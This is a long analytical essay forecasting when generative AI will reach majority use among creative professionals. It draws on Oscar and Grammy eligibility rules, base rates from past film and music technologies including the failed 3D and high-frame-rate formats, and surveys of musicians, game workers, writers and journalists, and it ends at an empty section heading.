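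This rule covers generative AI "and other digital tools" together, bans none of them, and leaves each voter to decide how much human authorship a film needs. In the same announcement, the Academy barred studios and members from publicly disparaging the techniques used in any film. A studio might now face a penalty if, during an Oscar campaign, it posted something like Pixar's joke about motion capture.

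On 1 May 2026 the Academy added stricter rules for acting and screenwriting. Actors can compete only with roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays "must be human-authored". The Academy also reserved the right to ask for more information about a film's use of AI and its human authorship. TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process* called the new wording the Academy's strongest dismissal yet of AI contributions.

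The acting rule clearly excludes an invented performer such as Tilly Norwood. Filmmakers used AI to include Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave* after his death, and his eligibility is less clear because the Academy would have to decide whether he performed the role. According to PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026), the Academy would not comment on Kilmer's eligibility and said it would review such cases individually.

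The Academy did not specify in its announcement how much AI help a writer may have before a screenplay stops being "human-authored". A historical drama whose writer used AI to check dates would presumably qualify, and a generated script would not. Many writers will work somewhere in between, perhaps by asking AI for ten versions of a line and rewriting one.

The 2026 rules set no equivalent test for editing, cinematography or visual effects. The "neither help nor harm" clause still covers an editor who uses AI to extend a shot.

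### The Grammy test of human authorship

The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, acted almost two years before the film academy. Michigan Public's *And the award goes to AI ft. humans* (2023) reported in June 2023 that an AI song would be eligible only if a human had contributed meaningfully to it. The current Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026) has three conditions for a work that contains AI material:

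- The human contribution must be "meaningful and more than de minimis", a legal term that the rulebook defines as too minor to matter.
- That contribution must be relevant to the category. Human-written lyrics or music count towards a songwriting award, and a human performance counts towards a performance award.
- Whoever made the AI material cannot receive a nomination for that part of the work.

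A song that a person wrote and a synthetic voice sang could compete for songwriting but not for vocal performance, while a generated song that a person sang could compete for performance but not for songwriting. A work with no human author cannot compete in any category.

The Recording Academy has much the same approach to samples, which are pieces of older recordings used in new ones. A recording with samples can compete for a songwriting award, but the writers of the sampled material cannot be nominees. In both cases the rules divide a recording into contributions and specify who can receive a prize for each.

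MyJoyOnline reported that the Recording Academy's chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., ruled out a prize for "someone who just prompted AI". People could still disagree about whether a producer who generates a hundred melodies, picks one and changes half the notes should be eligible. The Academy can demand information to verify an entry, and can disqualify it at its sole discretion if it finds too little human authorship. None of the rule changes in the Academy's *Changes Reflect Annual Member-Driven Process And Today's Growing Music Ecosystem* (2026) concerned AI.

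### Which rules could slow adoption

Awards bodies can exclude a tool, define a category, or require a human author. These rules differ in how much they discourage the occasional professional use that the forecast is meant to count.

| Rule | What it does | Occasional use of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar sentence on motion capture, 2010–2024 | Defines a category | Allowed if animators also worked frame by frame |
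| Oscar definition of animation, from 2025 | Defines a category by human creation | Apparently allowed |
| Oscar clause on AI, 2025 | Leaves the matter to voters | Allowed |
| Oscar acting and writing rules, 2026 | Require a human performer or author | Limit unclear for writers |
| Grammy rule, 2023 | Requires a human author | Allowed |

None of these rules excludes a tool completely. A photography competition would exclude one if it rejected every image containing generated pixels, since even a photographer who used AI only to remove a lamp post could not enter that picture. Such a rule would be most likely to slow adoption in a field where many professionals enter competitions and prizes bring in commissions. Photographers could still use the tool for clients and keep separate pictures for competitions.

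Rules that define a category have less influence, because a film that fails the definition can still compete in other categories. A motion-capture film that did not count as animation could still enter for best picture or visual effects. Studios kept releasing motion-capture films after the 2010 rule, but those that opened in 2011 had probably been in production before it, so they don't show how much the rule influenced later decisions.

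Requiring a human author discourages replacing the writer or performer with AI, but not most uses of AI as an assistant. A songwriter can generate a drum pattern and still meet the Grammy conditions for songwriting. The rules may therefore slow the spread of fully generated work without much changing the share of songwriters who use AI every week. Whether they slow it depends on how much the people who make such work care about prizes, and most films and records never compete for an Oscar or a Grammy.

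Disclosure of AI use could matter more than eligibility rules. PetaPixel reports a widespread belief that *The Brutalist* lost the best picture award because of the revelation that AI was used on its accents, although Brody still won best actor. It also reports that Hollywood has since kept quiet about its use of AI. Nobody can test this explanation for the loss, but filmmakers who believe it have a reason to conceal AI use whatever the rules are. The Academy's new right to ask questions could reveal more AI use, or it could lead some producers not to keep records.

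Awards rules are therefore a weak reason to add years to a forecast of the share of editors or musicians who use generative AI. They are a stronger reason to add years for the Metaculus question about a critically acclaimed film made wholly by AI. A film with a generated script and generated performers cannot compete for the writing and acting Oscars, which gives ambitious filmmakers a reason to keep at least some people in those jobs.

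## Calculating the base rate, with failed technologies counted

Film editing, digital cameras, computer animation, synthesizers and Auto-Tune took a median of 13 years to go from the first practical product to majority use. But all five succeeded, so they cannot show how often a new tool fails to catch on. Studios promoted stereoscopic 3D and high-frame-rate film heavily after 2007, and neither came close to replacing ordinary filming. Including these two failures raises the median by only about a year, but makes it much less certain that generative AI will reach majority use.

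### Choosing the cases

A forecaster should write the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out. Otherwise the list will consist of the tools people remember, which are mostly the ones still in use.

A workable rule is to include any production tool that was sold to professionals and used on a major release. Generative AI meets this rule. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* (January 2026) mentions a Netflix original series with AI-generated footage in its final version. The rule leaves out tools that failed before reaching that stage, which generative AI has already reached.

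The forecaster also has to decide what counts as one technology. Here, products that do the same job for the same people count as one. Lucasfilm's EditDroid did the same job as the Avid, so it is part of the slow start of nonlinear editing and not a separate failure. By the same rule, 3D films count as one technology, although Follows's *How are 3D movies performing at the box office* describes booms and busts in the 1950s, 1980s and 2010s. Counting every wave and every product separately would give at least four failures where the table below has one.

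Many more tools would qualify, including samplers, drum machines, motion capture and news photographers' digital cameras, but nobody seems to have published yearly counts for them. The table therefore covers only technologies with usable dates, and it could easily be missing failures that nobody measured.

### The comparison table

We count the years from two events. The first practical product is the first one on sale that professionals could use for ordinary paid work. The first major release is the first prominent film or record that used the tool.

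| Technology | First practical product | First major release | Crossover year | Years from product | Years from release | 10–90 time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film editing | 1989 | 1992 | 1995 | 6 | 3 | About 3 years | Fair: press figures and one editor's memory |
| Digital cameras | 2000 | 2002 | 2013 | 13 | 11 | About 10 years | Good: yearly counts |
| Computer animation | 1991 or earlier | 1995 | 2005 | 14 or more | 10 | About 4 years on the steepest part | Good: yearly counts |
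| Synthesizers | 1970 | 1968 | About 1985 | 15 | 17 | Unknown | Weak: press descriptions |
| Auto-Tune | 1997 | 1998 | About 2004 | 7 | 6 | Unknown | Weak: insiders' estimates |
| Digital effects | 1991 or earlier | 1982 | No yearly count | Unknown | At least 11 | Unknown | Very weak: landmark films |
| 3D film | 2007 or earlier | 2007 or earlier | Not reached by 2025 | Over 18 | Over 18 | None | Good: yearly counts |
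| High-frame-rate film | 2012 or earlier | 2012 | Not reached by 2025 | Over 13 | Over 13 | None | Fair: cinema and film counts |

For digital cameras, the first practical product is Sony's CineAlta, which ran at film's 24 frames per second and which George Lucas used to shoot *Attack of the Clones* in 2000. Counting from the earlier Sony system that filmmakers used for *Julia and Julia* in 1987 would give 26 years, and counting from the CMX 600 of 1971 would give 24 years for film editing, but neither system was good enough for most feature work.

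The crossover dates for the two music technologies are guesses within wide ranges, 1983 to 1988 for synthesizers and 2000 to 2010 for Auto-Tune. The synthesizer dates are also in an unusual order, because Wendy Carlos had a hit album made with Moog's early modules two years before the Minimoog reached shops.

Leaving out effects, which have no crossover date, the five successes took 6, 7, 13, 14 and 15 years to reach crossover from the first practical product, with a median of 13. From the first major release they took 3, 6, 10, 11 and 17 years, with a median of 10. Any dates within the ranges guessed for music leave the first median at 13 and the second between 10 and 11.

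The range is more sensitive to the guesses. If synthesizers became standard in 1988 instead of 1985, the longest time from the first product would be 18 years, not 15. If engineers were tuning most vocals by 2000, the shortest would be three years.

### How 3D film rose and stalled

A 3D film shows each eye a slightly different picture, so the scene seems to have depth. Viewers usually wear glasses, and tickets cost more. The latest boom started with *Avatar* in 2009, although cinemas had shown a few digital 3D films before that.

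The figures below cover the US and Canada. Those up to 2016 come from the MPAA's *2016 Theatrical Market Statistics Report* (2017). The film counts from 2017 onward come from the *2021 THEME Report* by the same organization, now called the Motion Picture Association, and the 2017 revenue share comes from Display Daily's *MPAA*. The revenue share includes only 3D showings, so it excludes tickets to 2D showings of 3D films such as *Avatar*.

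| Year | 3D share of ticket revenue | 3D films released | 3D share of all films released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1% | 6 | 1.0% |
| 2008 | 2% | 8 | 1.3% |
| 2009 | 10% | 20 | 3.6% |
| 2010 | 21% | 26 | 4.6% |
| 2011 | 18% | 45 | 7.4% |
| 2012 | 17% | 40 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 16% | 45 | 6.8% |
| 2014 | 14% | 47 | 6.6% |
| 2015 | 15% | 40 | 5.6% |
| 2016 | 14% | 52 | 7.2% |
| 2017 | 12% | 40 | 4.6% |
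| 2018 | No figure | 33 | 3.8% |
| 2019 | No figure | 33 | 3.3% |

The later report also revised the older numbers, lowering the count of 3D films in 2016 from 52 to 45 and raising the total number of releases. Part of the drop between 2016 and 2017 therefore comes from a change in counting. The decline after 2017 is real and began before the pandemic closed cinemas.

In early 2011, 3D looked likely to reach a majority of ticket revenue. Its share had risen from 10% to 21% in a year, which increased the ratio of 3D revenue to other revenue from 1:9 to about 1:3.8, a factor of 2.4. On a logistic curve rising at that rate, 3D would have passed half of all ticket revenue about a year and a half later, by 2012. Digital cameras also had a 21% share in 2008, though of releases instead of revenue, and they later reached a majority. The number of 3D films was a better warning, since under 5% of releases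 were in 3D even in its best year for revenue.

A shortage of equipment does not explain why 3D cinema stalled. According to Researchscape's *US 3D cinema infrastructure up but revenues down*, the number of 3D screens in the US and Canada rose by 61% from 2010 to 2011, from 8,505 to 13,695, and the number of 3D releases rose by 73%. Revenue from 3D showings still fell by 18%. Missing complements had held back digital editing and digital cameras, but 3D cinema had its complements in place when revenue fell.

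The share of British box-office revenue from 3D releases fell from over a quarter in 2010 to 3.6% in 2023. There were some early signs of this in a YouGov survey of almost 3,000 people in Britain, taken a couple of years after *Avatar*. Follows reports that under a quarter of respondents thought 3D improved a visit to the cinema, and only 17% disagreed that it was a passing phase.

Counting equipment would have led to the opposite conclusion. By 2021, 61% of the world's digital screens could show 3D, as could 79% of those in the Asia-Pacific region, according to the Motion Picture Association. Cinemas had adopted 3D by that measure, but film-makers and audiences mostly had not. 3D revenue held up longer worldwide than in America. It stayed above $8 billion for three years, then fell by 20% to $6.7 billion in 2018, according to TheWrap's *How Disney Blockbusters Boost a Fizzling 3D Format*.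 The 2018 total was about 16% of the world's box office.

3D has survived for a few films that suit it. The Walt Disney Company reported that 3D showings brought in 56% of the domestic opening weekend revenue of *Avatar: Fire and Ash* in December 2025. Follows thinks the format will probably return in some other form. But the base rate is about ordinary features, and film-makers were less likely to shoot those in 3D in 2025 than in 2011.

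### High-frame-rate film

Most films run at 24 frames per second. A high-frame-rate film runs at 48 or more, which makes fast movement look smoother. Supporters say it also makes 3D easier to watch, but many viewers find that it makes a film look like television.

Peter Jackson shot the three *Hobbit* films at 48 frames per second. Before the first opened in December 2012, the Los Angeles Times' *'The Hobbit' to play in high frame rate at 450 theaters* reported that about 450 cinemas in the US and Canada would show the 48-frame version. A film of that size usually opened in around 4,000 cinemas, so the format would reach roughly one in nine. Critics and many fans disliked it, according to Engadget's *Peter Jackson promises improved high frame rate showing for The Hobbit* (2013).

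The number of cinemas showing the second Hobbit film in high frame rate in 2013 was nearly double that for the first. TheWrap's *'Hobbit' Sequel's High Frame Rate Theaters Nearly Doubled* reports up to 750 cinemas, and Engadget reports 812 screens. TheWrap also reports that the studio and Jackson, who in 2012 had called the format the future of film, hoped it would stay out of the spotlight. A forecaster who counted only cinemas would have seen growth of at least two-thirds in a year and missed that the studio and Jackson had stopped advertising the format.

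Few directors followed Jackson in using high frame rates. Ang Lee shot *Gemini Man* (2019) at 120 frames per second, but only 14 American cinemas could show it at that speed in 3D, according to Film Stories. Before 2024, almost no year had more than one or two new high-frame-rate features. Four came out in 2024 and five in 2025, but studios had used software to convert most of them from ordinary footage. Several hundred films open in American cinemas in a normal year, so these were still around 1% of releases.

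Only 22 people made forecasts for Metaculus' *When will a high frame rate film be awarded an Academy Award?* (2021). Their median forecast was August 2030, and they gave a 10.2% chance that no such film would win by the end of 2060, the last date the question covered. A forecast of majority use should also allow for the possibility that it never happens, and that allowance should be much larger for a technology that has stalled.

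### Selection bias and censored cases

Counting only successful technologies biases the base rate in two ways. It makes adoption look certain, because every tool on the list spread, and it makes adoption look quick, because a slow technology joins the list only once it has finished spreading. In a table drawn up in 2005, digital cameras would have looked like a failure, because only about a tenth of films used them 18 years after Sony's high-definition system had been on a film set.

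No one can be certain that 3D or high-frame-rate film will never reach a majority. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened. For high-frame-rate film, we know only that the time to majority is longer than 13 years. Leaving the case out would bring back the selection bias, and entering it as exactly 13 years would record a success that did not happen.

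The median can include censored cases without a guess about how they will turn out. Adding 3D and high-frame-rate film makes seven cases, so the median is the fourth shortest time. Counting from the first major release, the four shortest times are 3, 6, 10 and 11 years. Both stalled technologies have already taken longer than 11 years, so the median is 11 whatever happens to them. Counting from the first practical product, adding them raises the median from 13 to about 14 years.

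The average is a worse summary here because it needs a number for every case, and the two stalled technologies don't have one. Including them also removes the upper end of the range, which was 17 years from the first major release.

A method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate uses more of the information in a censored case. It multiplies together the shares of cases that get through each year without reaching a majority:

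S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … 

Here n is the number of cases still under observation at a given point, d is the number that reach a majority at that point, and S(t) is the estimated share that have not reached a majority after t years. Measured from first major release, one of seven cases reached a majority after 3 years, one of the remaining six after 6, one of five after 10 and one of four after 11. Multiplying the shares that did not reach a majority at each of these points gives 3/7, so an estimated 43% had not reached one after 11 years.

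High-frame-rate film then drops out of the calculation at 13 years, the longest anyone has observed it, leaving only synthesizers and 3D. Synthesizers cross at 17 years, which halves the remaining share to 21%.

The estimate implies that about 79% of tools reach a majority within 17 years, compared with five out of seven, or 71%, in a simple count. It is higher because the method assumes that cases no longer observed have the same chances as those still being followed. That assumption is reasonable for a patient who moves away during a medical trial, but doubtful for a film format that most directors have tried and ignored.

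It is simpler to forecast first whether a tool reaches a majority, and then how long it takes if it does. For the first part, a standard correction for small samples is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next case as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n cases. The estimate is 6/7, or 86%, with the five successes alone, and 6/9, or 67%, with the two stalled technologies added.

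That figure is uncertain. 3D and high-frame-rate film were not independent cases, because Jackson presented the faster frame rate as an improvement to 3D, and all 450 cinemas that showed the first *Hobbit* film at 48 frames per second showed it in 3D. Treating the two as one failure would raise the estimate to 6/8, or 75%. A few more unrecorded failures would lower it to about half. Kahneman's curriculum expert, who had watched other textbook teams, estimated that about 40% never finished. A forecaster should not assume that creative technologies fail much less often just because their failures are harder to look up.

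### How much five cases can support

Five cases are too few to fit a distribution with any confidence, but there is a simple calculation that assumes very little about its shape. Put the five adoption times in order. They divide the line into six gaps: one below the shortest time, four between neighbouring times, and one above the longest. If nothing distinguishes the next case from the earlier ones, it is equally likely to fall into any of the six. Four of them lie inside the observed range, so the chance of landing there is 4/6, or 67%. For n cases the formula is:

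P = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

*Nonparametric predictive inference for future order statistics* gives the general version, in which all orderings of the past and future observations are equally likely. Each arrangement of m future cases among n past ones then has a probability of 1 divided by the number of ways to choose n items from n + m. A single future case has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of falling in any given gap.

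The range becomes much less reliable as cases are dropped. Film editing, digital cameras and computer animation are the only successes for which the table has yearly counts or close substitutes. With three cases, the chance that the next falls inside the range is 50%, and with two it is one in three. The formula also doesn't limit how far outside the range the next case might fall, so if the range is 3 to 17 years, a slower tool could take 18 years or 60.

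The calculation depends on the cases being interchangeable, meaning that a forecaster who had not seen the results would have no reason to expect any one to spread faster than another. Someone who thinks generative AI will spread faster because it arrives over the internet, or slower because its legal position is unsettled, has a reason to adjust these percentages.

Digital projection has no row in the table because it fails the inclusion rule, since cinemas use projectors to show films and not to make them. Even a broader rule should count digital cameras and projectors as one case, because cases must also be independent to count separately. Digital shooting brought its full benefits only once cinemas had digital projectors, and the two changes reached their crossovers in 2011 and 2013. Follows found that cinemas in Britain, too, were almost entirely digital by 2013.

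If projectors were counted as a sixth success, the estimated chance that the next case falls inside the range would rise from 67% to 71%. The estimated chance of adoption would rise too. Both increases would be unjustified because they would come from counting much of the same event twice.

### Applying the base rate to generative AI

The usual start date for generative AI is 2022, when companies released image generators to the public and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In the table, the counts of years to majority use for film editing and cameras range from 3 to 13 across the two start events. Adding these counts to 2022 puts majority use of generative AI between 2025 and 2035, if it happens at all.

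The early end of that window depends on mixing the two start events. The three-year figure for film editing counts from 1992, when editors had already cut four features digitally. Generative AI in 2022 was at an earlier stage, with products that professionals had only begun to try. Matching like with like gives a later start to the window:

| Start event for generative AI | Year | Film editing and cameras only | All five successes | Median of the five |
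|---|---|---|---|---|
| First practical product | 2022 | 2028–2035 | 2028–2037 | 2035 |
| First major release | 2025 | 2028–2036 | 2028–2042 | 2035 |
| Mixed: shortest and longest times from either event | 2022 | 2025–2035 | Not used | Not used |

The 2025 date in the table is for film and television and refers to *El Eternauta*, the Netflix series with AI-generated final footage. Both counts give a median of 2035, but their agreement adds little support for that date because both medians come from the same five crossover dates.

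A forecaster could defend 2025 as the early end by arguing that Avid's 24-frame Film Composer of 1992 was the first practical editing product for cinema, which would mean film editing took three years to make the transition. The evidence does not settle whether to count from that product, and the choice moves the early end of the forecast by three years. The start date for generative AI is also open to choice. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 text model in 2020, and counting from then would move the whole 3-to-13-year window earlier, to between 2023 and 2033.

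Treating the products of 2022 as more like the CMX 600 than the Avid would change the estimate most. Majority use came 24 years after the CMX 600 in film editing and 26 years after *Julia and Julia* in cameras. The same intervals from 2022 would put majority use of generative AI between 2046 and 2048. This looks unlikely for illustrators and writers, who could use the early products for some professional work immediately. It is more plausible for feature film editors, if current video tools turn out to lack something as basic as the disk storage that editors lacked in 1971.

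The chance of reaching majority use at all is 67%, and if that happens, the chance that the timing falls within the range of the five cases is also 67%. Multiplying the two gives a 44% chance that majority use arrives between 2028 and 2037, counting from 2022. There is an 11% chance that it arrives earlier, an 11% chance that it arrives later, and a 33% chance that it never does.

These percentages are a starting point. They don't account for anything learned since 2022, although surveys of working professionals can show how far adoption has gone. They are also based on counts of films and records, while the forecast is about people, so the dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

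The 33% chance of failure may also be too high for technologies that audiences don't notice. 3D and high-frame-rate film had to win over audiences, who could see the difference and had to pay for it, while tools such as digital editing did not. A forecaster who expects audiences not to notice most professional uses of generative AI could reasonably lower the figure, but one who expects a backlash from audiences should not.

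### McKinsey's forecast from ten past innovations

McKinsey used a similar method, but to study who would gain and lose money from AI, and how much. Its consultants interviewed more than 20 people from the film and television business and examined ten of the most significant past innovations in making and distributing video.

McKinsey's main estimate comes from three of those shifts: from stage plays to cinema, from scheduled television to streaming, and from long videos to short ones. In each, according to McKinsey, the older business lost revenue in the five years after the new one became widely adopted, by 35% on average. Applying this pattern to revenue forecasts, McKinsey estimates that AI could redistribute about $60 billion a year within five years of mass adoption. The two figures imply that the 35% was applied to about $170 billion of yearly revenue.

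The $60 billion estimate applies within five years of mass adoption, which McKinsey defines as the point when use of AI overtakes use of the older technology. That point is the crossover year, where the adoption times in the table end, so the estimate doesn't predict how soon the change will come. Reading "within five years" as by 2031 assumes that mass adoption had already happened when the report came out. If the crossover happens between 2028 and 2037, the five years would end between 2033 and 2042.

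A list of the most significant past innovations has a selection bias because it leaves out those that failed, so it can't show how likely AI is to fail. McKinsey makes its estimate conditional on AI overtaking the older technology, which is the right way to use such a list. But readers can easily miss that condition when the $60 billion is quoted on its own.

The 35% is also an average of only three cases, and the report does not give the three separate losses. Even if it did, a fourth case would have a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and the largest. All three were changes in what audiences watched or how it reached them, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an editor at an existing studio starts using an AI tool. They may be a fair guide if AI leads to new kinds of entertainment, which McKinsey considers the least likely of its three outcomes.

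In another of the report's comparisons, McKinsey says that broadcast television contributed to a 38% fall in the number of American cinemas between 1930 and 1957. That loss is similar to the 35%, but it took 27 years instead of five. The period includes the Depression and the years before most homes had a television, so starting in 1930 makes the effect of television look slower than it was.

In one figure that does have a date, McKinsey estimates that some form of AI could affect about $10 billion of what American companies will spend on original programmes and films in 2030, around a fifth of the total. This estimate comes from the interviews and McKinsey's own analysis of production budgets, not from the ten innovations. It measures spending that AI could affect, not the share of workers who will be using the tools by then.

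The report offers computer-generated imagery as a precedent for the speed of adoption. Bryn Mooser of the AI film studio Asteria, an interviewee, points out that Industrial Light & Magic opened nearly two decades before *Jurassic Park* changed the industry. But the company began by filming physical models for *Star Wars*, so its founding is a poor starting point for measuring how quickly computer imagery was adopted. The gap between *Tron* and *Jurassic Park* is 11 years.

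## How far creative workers have adopted generative AI so far

Most musicians and journalists in recent surveys had tried some form of AI in their work, but only about one in five musicians used it regularly. Just over a third of game workers used generative AI in their jobs, and about 7% used it to make parts of a game. Whether more than half of a creative profession has adopted generative AI therefore depends mostly on what counts as use.

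The three choices that matter for film editing also matter here. If the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a survey from late 2025 measures adoption after three years, and one from mid-2026 measures it after about three and a half.

Surveys also differ in whether they count companies or people, and in what they count as adoption. Adoption may mean having ever tried AI, using it regularly, or including its output in finished work. An even stricter measure is the share of the work that AI does.

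### British creative businesses

The most detailed figures by subsector come from Britain. *AI Adoption Plan* (Sally Davies, June 2026), a report to the UK government by its AI champion for the creative industries, gives the share of businesses using AI.

| Subsector | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| IT, software and computer services | 60% |
| Design and designer fashion | 53% |
| Film, TV, video and photography | 44% |
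| Music, performing and visual arts | 22% |
| All creative businesses | 51% |
| All UK businesses | 33% |

The British government counts software as a creative industry, and software firms raise the average to 51%. Of the other three subsectors, only design is above half.

Davies does not define "using AI". The figures probably come from the official Business Insights and Conditions Survey, which Davies cites on the obstacles firms face. According to the British statistics agency ONS, a business counts as a user in that survey if it reports using at least one AI technology. These technologies include language models and image generators, but also machine learning for processing data, and robotics. A film company that used machine learning only to sort its footage could therefore be among the 44%.

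ONS found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees, across all industries, used AI in June 2026. Only 10% of those users said they used it extensively, which is 3–4% of all businesses that size. Davies reports that most creative firms use AI for office work, such as cost forecasting and pricing, before they use it for creative work.

Business figures can also understate how many people use AI. ONS found that 55% of employed and self-employed people in Great Britain used AI for work or education in May and June 2026, well above the share of businesses using it. Some of these people were presumably using tools their employers had not bought.

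### Musicians, game workers, writers and journalists

Surveys of individuals are more comparable to the forecast, which is about people in an occupation. In February 2026 the recording magazine Sound On Sound published a survey of almost 1,200 music creators, which Inglis reports in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*. About one in five described themselves as regular users of AI products, around half said their use was occasional or experimental, and fewer than 20% had no interest in learning or using the tools.

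Together, the first two groups suggest that about 70% had at least tried AI. But "occasional or experimental" covers both a producer who uses an AI tool on a paid job every month and one who generated a song once out of curiosity. The tools also included assistive ones for tasks such as vocal tuning and drum editing, so the figures do not measure generative AI alone.

Inglis considers the sample representative because over 70% of respondents were professionals with more than ten years' experience. That is a weak reason, since people chose whether to answer. Sonarworks, which commissioned the survey, sells an AI vocalist. The respondents' experience could also make adoption look lower than it is, if music producers are like film directors, among whom newcomers switched to digital cameras first.

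In the Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), published in January, 36% of more than 2,300 game workers answered yes to the question "Do you use generative AI tools as part of your job?" The respondents filled in the survey between 4 November and 5 December 2025, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views, unionization*, and a little over half lived in the US.

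Among respondents at game studios, 30% used generative AI, compared with 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. When GDC asked whether anyone at the respondent's company or department used the tools, 52% said yes. The margin of error was three points, so the true share could be below half.

Among GDC survey respondents who used generative AI, 81% used it for research or brainstorming and 47% for emails and other daily tasks. Only 19% generated assets, such as images or sounds for a game, and 5% made features that players would interact with. The last two groups are about 7% and 2% of everyone surveyed.

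A consortium led by the American agency Gotham Ghostwriters surveyed 1,481 working writers in summer 2025 for its *AI Writer Survey* (2025). Of the 291 fiction authors who responded, 42% used AI at least sometimes, according to Publishers Weekly's *New report examines writers attitudes toward AI* (2025). Sponsors helped circulate the survey, so it was not a random sample.

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that a third of published novelists in Britain said they used AI in their writing process, mainly for "non-creative" tasks such as looking things up. An earlier Society of Authors survey, in 2024, found that 22% of British writers used generative AI. The surveys covered different groups, so the difference is only loose evidence of growth.

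The best survey is of journalists, though it is two years old. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. It defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based automation and asked how often respondents used AI for each of 31 listed tasks. On this measure, 56% used AI at least weekly, 27% used it daily, and 16% had never used it.

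The researchers had first asked a general question about how often respondents worked with AI, and it produced lower figures. They reported that 36% of men and 30% of women used AI at least weekly. Those figures can't average to 56%, so they must come from the general question, which would put its overall result at about a third. The share of these journalists who reported using AI at least weekly was therefore about a third or 56%, depending on whether the researchers had reminded them what AI could do.

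The journalists also used AI mostly for tasks other than writing stories. About half used it for transcription or captions at least once a month, but only 10% used it to generate first drafts, 6% to generate still images and 2% to generate video.

The highest figures come from companies that sell the tools. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book on AI in the creative industries, cites an Adobe survey in which 86% of 16,000 creators in eight countries used generative AI. This figure is a poor guide to working professionals, because Adobe builds such tools into its software and "creator" can include people who post online for fun. Adoption is hardest to judge among illustrators, since none of the surveys above reports on them separately.

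### Uploads and listening

The French streaming service Deezer uses a program that detects fully AI-generated music to measure its share of daily uploads. When the program started in January 2025, Deezer was receiving 10,000 such tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* (2026). By January 2026 the number was 60,000, or 39% of daily uploads. In April Deezer (2026) reported almost 75,000, or 44%. In July AI tracks passed half of daily uploads for the first time, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) on the French technology site Clubic.

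In October, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reported nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up over half of uploads on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

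AI music makes up a large share of the music supply but has a tiny share of the audience. In its early years, computer animation, by contrast, took a larger share of ticket revenue than of films.

Deezer's policies explain some of the gap, because it removes AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists. People would presumably listen to them more on a service that recommended them. The count also leaves out songs that people made with some help from AI, and most professional musicians may use AI this way.

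The uploads do not show that AI tracks have replaced human ones. The January and April figures imply that Deezer received about 94,000 other tracks a day in January and 95,000 in April, so AI tracks were adding to a nearly constant flow of other music. Growth in AI uploads has also slowed, from a sixfold rise during 2025 to a rise of about half between January and October 2026. Because one person can upload thousands of tracks, the AI share of uploads is a poor measure of how many musicians use the tools.

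Measured adoption among listeners also depends on the threshold. Deezer (2026) reported that more than 53,000 people joined it from other streaming services in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no such tracks.

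### AI in mainstream film production

Film is harder to measure because no one can count AI use from the finished picture. Two Australian media researchers, Binns and Thomas (2026), report in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that most studio features use AI-assisted software to break scripts down into props, locations and people, and to plan schedules and budgets. After the shoot, editors and sound crews use AI for first-pass cuts and audio clean-up. AI-assisted dubbing and subtitling are now standard at streaming services.

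Binns and Thomas don't give a count of films to support the word "most". Their examples also mix generative AI with older machine learning. The effects crew on *Dune: Part Two* used machine learning to turn characters' eyes blue, while the makers of *Emilia Pérez* used AI to clone a voice.

Effects and animation studios distinguish more carefully between generative AI and other AI tools. Davies describes how Framestore, a British visual effects company, uses what it calls directed AI for repetitive jobs such as rotoscoping. The animation studio Aardman has a similar tool that finds and repairs faulty frames, and it does 70% to 80% of the work in that process. Only specific teams at Aardman are exploring generative AI. Both studios would count as AI users in a business survey, even if none of their released footage was made with generative AI.

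More than half of mainstream films now probably use AI at some stage, since one AI scheduling tool or one set of AI-generated subtitles is enough to count. The share with generated images in the final cut is probably much lower. Counting any use of AI has the same weakness as counting every film with a digitally erased wire as a computer-effects film.

### How much use people conceal

Davies compares AI use in British film and television to an iceberg, with most of it experimental or behind the scenes. One reason is that clients differ on whether they accept it. *AI & Emerging Technology Adoption in the Cultural and Creative Industries*, a study by Vincent, Prince-Hodges and colleagues for the British government, drew on focus groups with 20 small creative businesses in September 2025 and conversations with technology leaders at larger ones. Some clients encouraged AI use and others banned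 it, so firms tended to keep it to work that clients would not see. In Hollywood, guild contracts also limit AI use.

Surveys miss some AI use. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* interviewed 3,500 businesses, asking for the person in charge of technology, and acknowledges that this cannot reveal what staff do without telling the company. Journalists may also hide their use from colleagues. Story research was the fourth most common task for which British journalists said they used AI, but the eighth most common use they had seen at their outlets. The Reuters Institute suggests that some people are uncomfortable admitting that they use AI.

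Only 6% of the music creators said they would prefer to deliberately conceal their use of AI. A large majority favoured either full openness or "situational disclosure", meaning they would admit it if someone asked. Listeners who don't ask creators in the second group won't be told, so more AI use goes undisclosed than the 6% figure suggests.

Even so, concealment would have to be very common for more than half of game workers to be using generative AI. Only 36% say they use it, so at least 28% of users would have to be denying it on a survey. Workers have little reason to lie to a conference organiser about their tools, although some may not think of a feature built into their usual software as generative AI.

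### Software, mathematics and the general public

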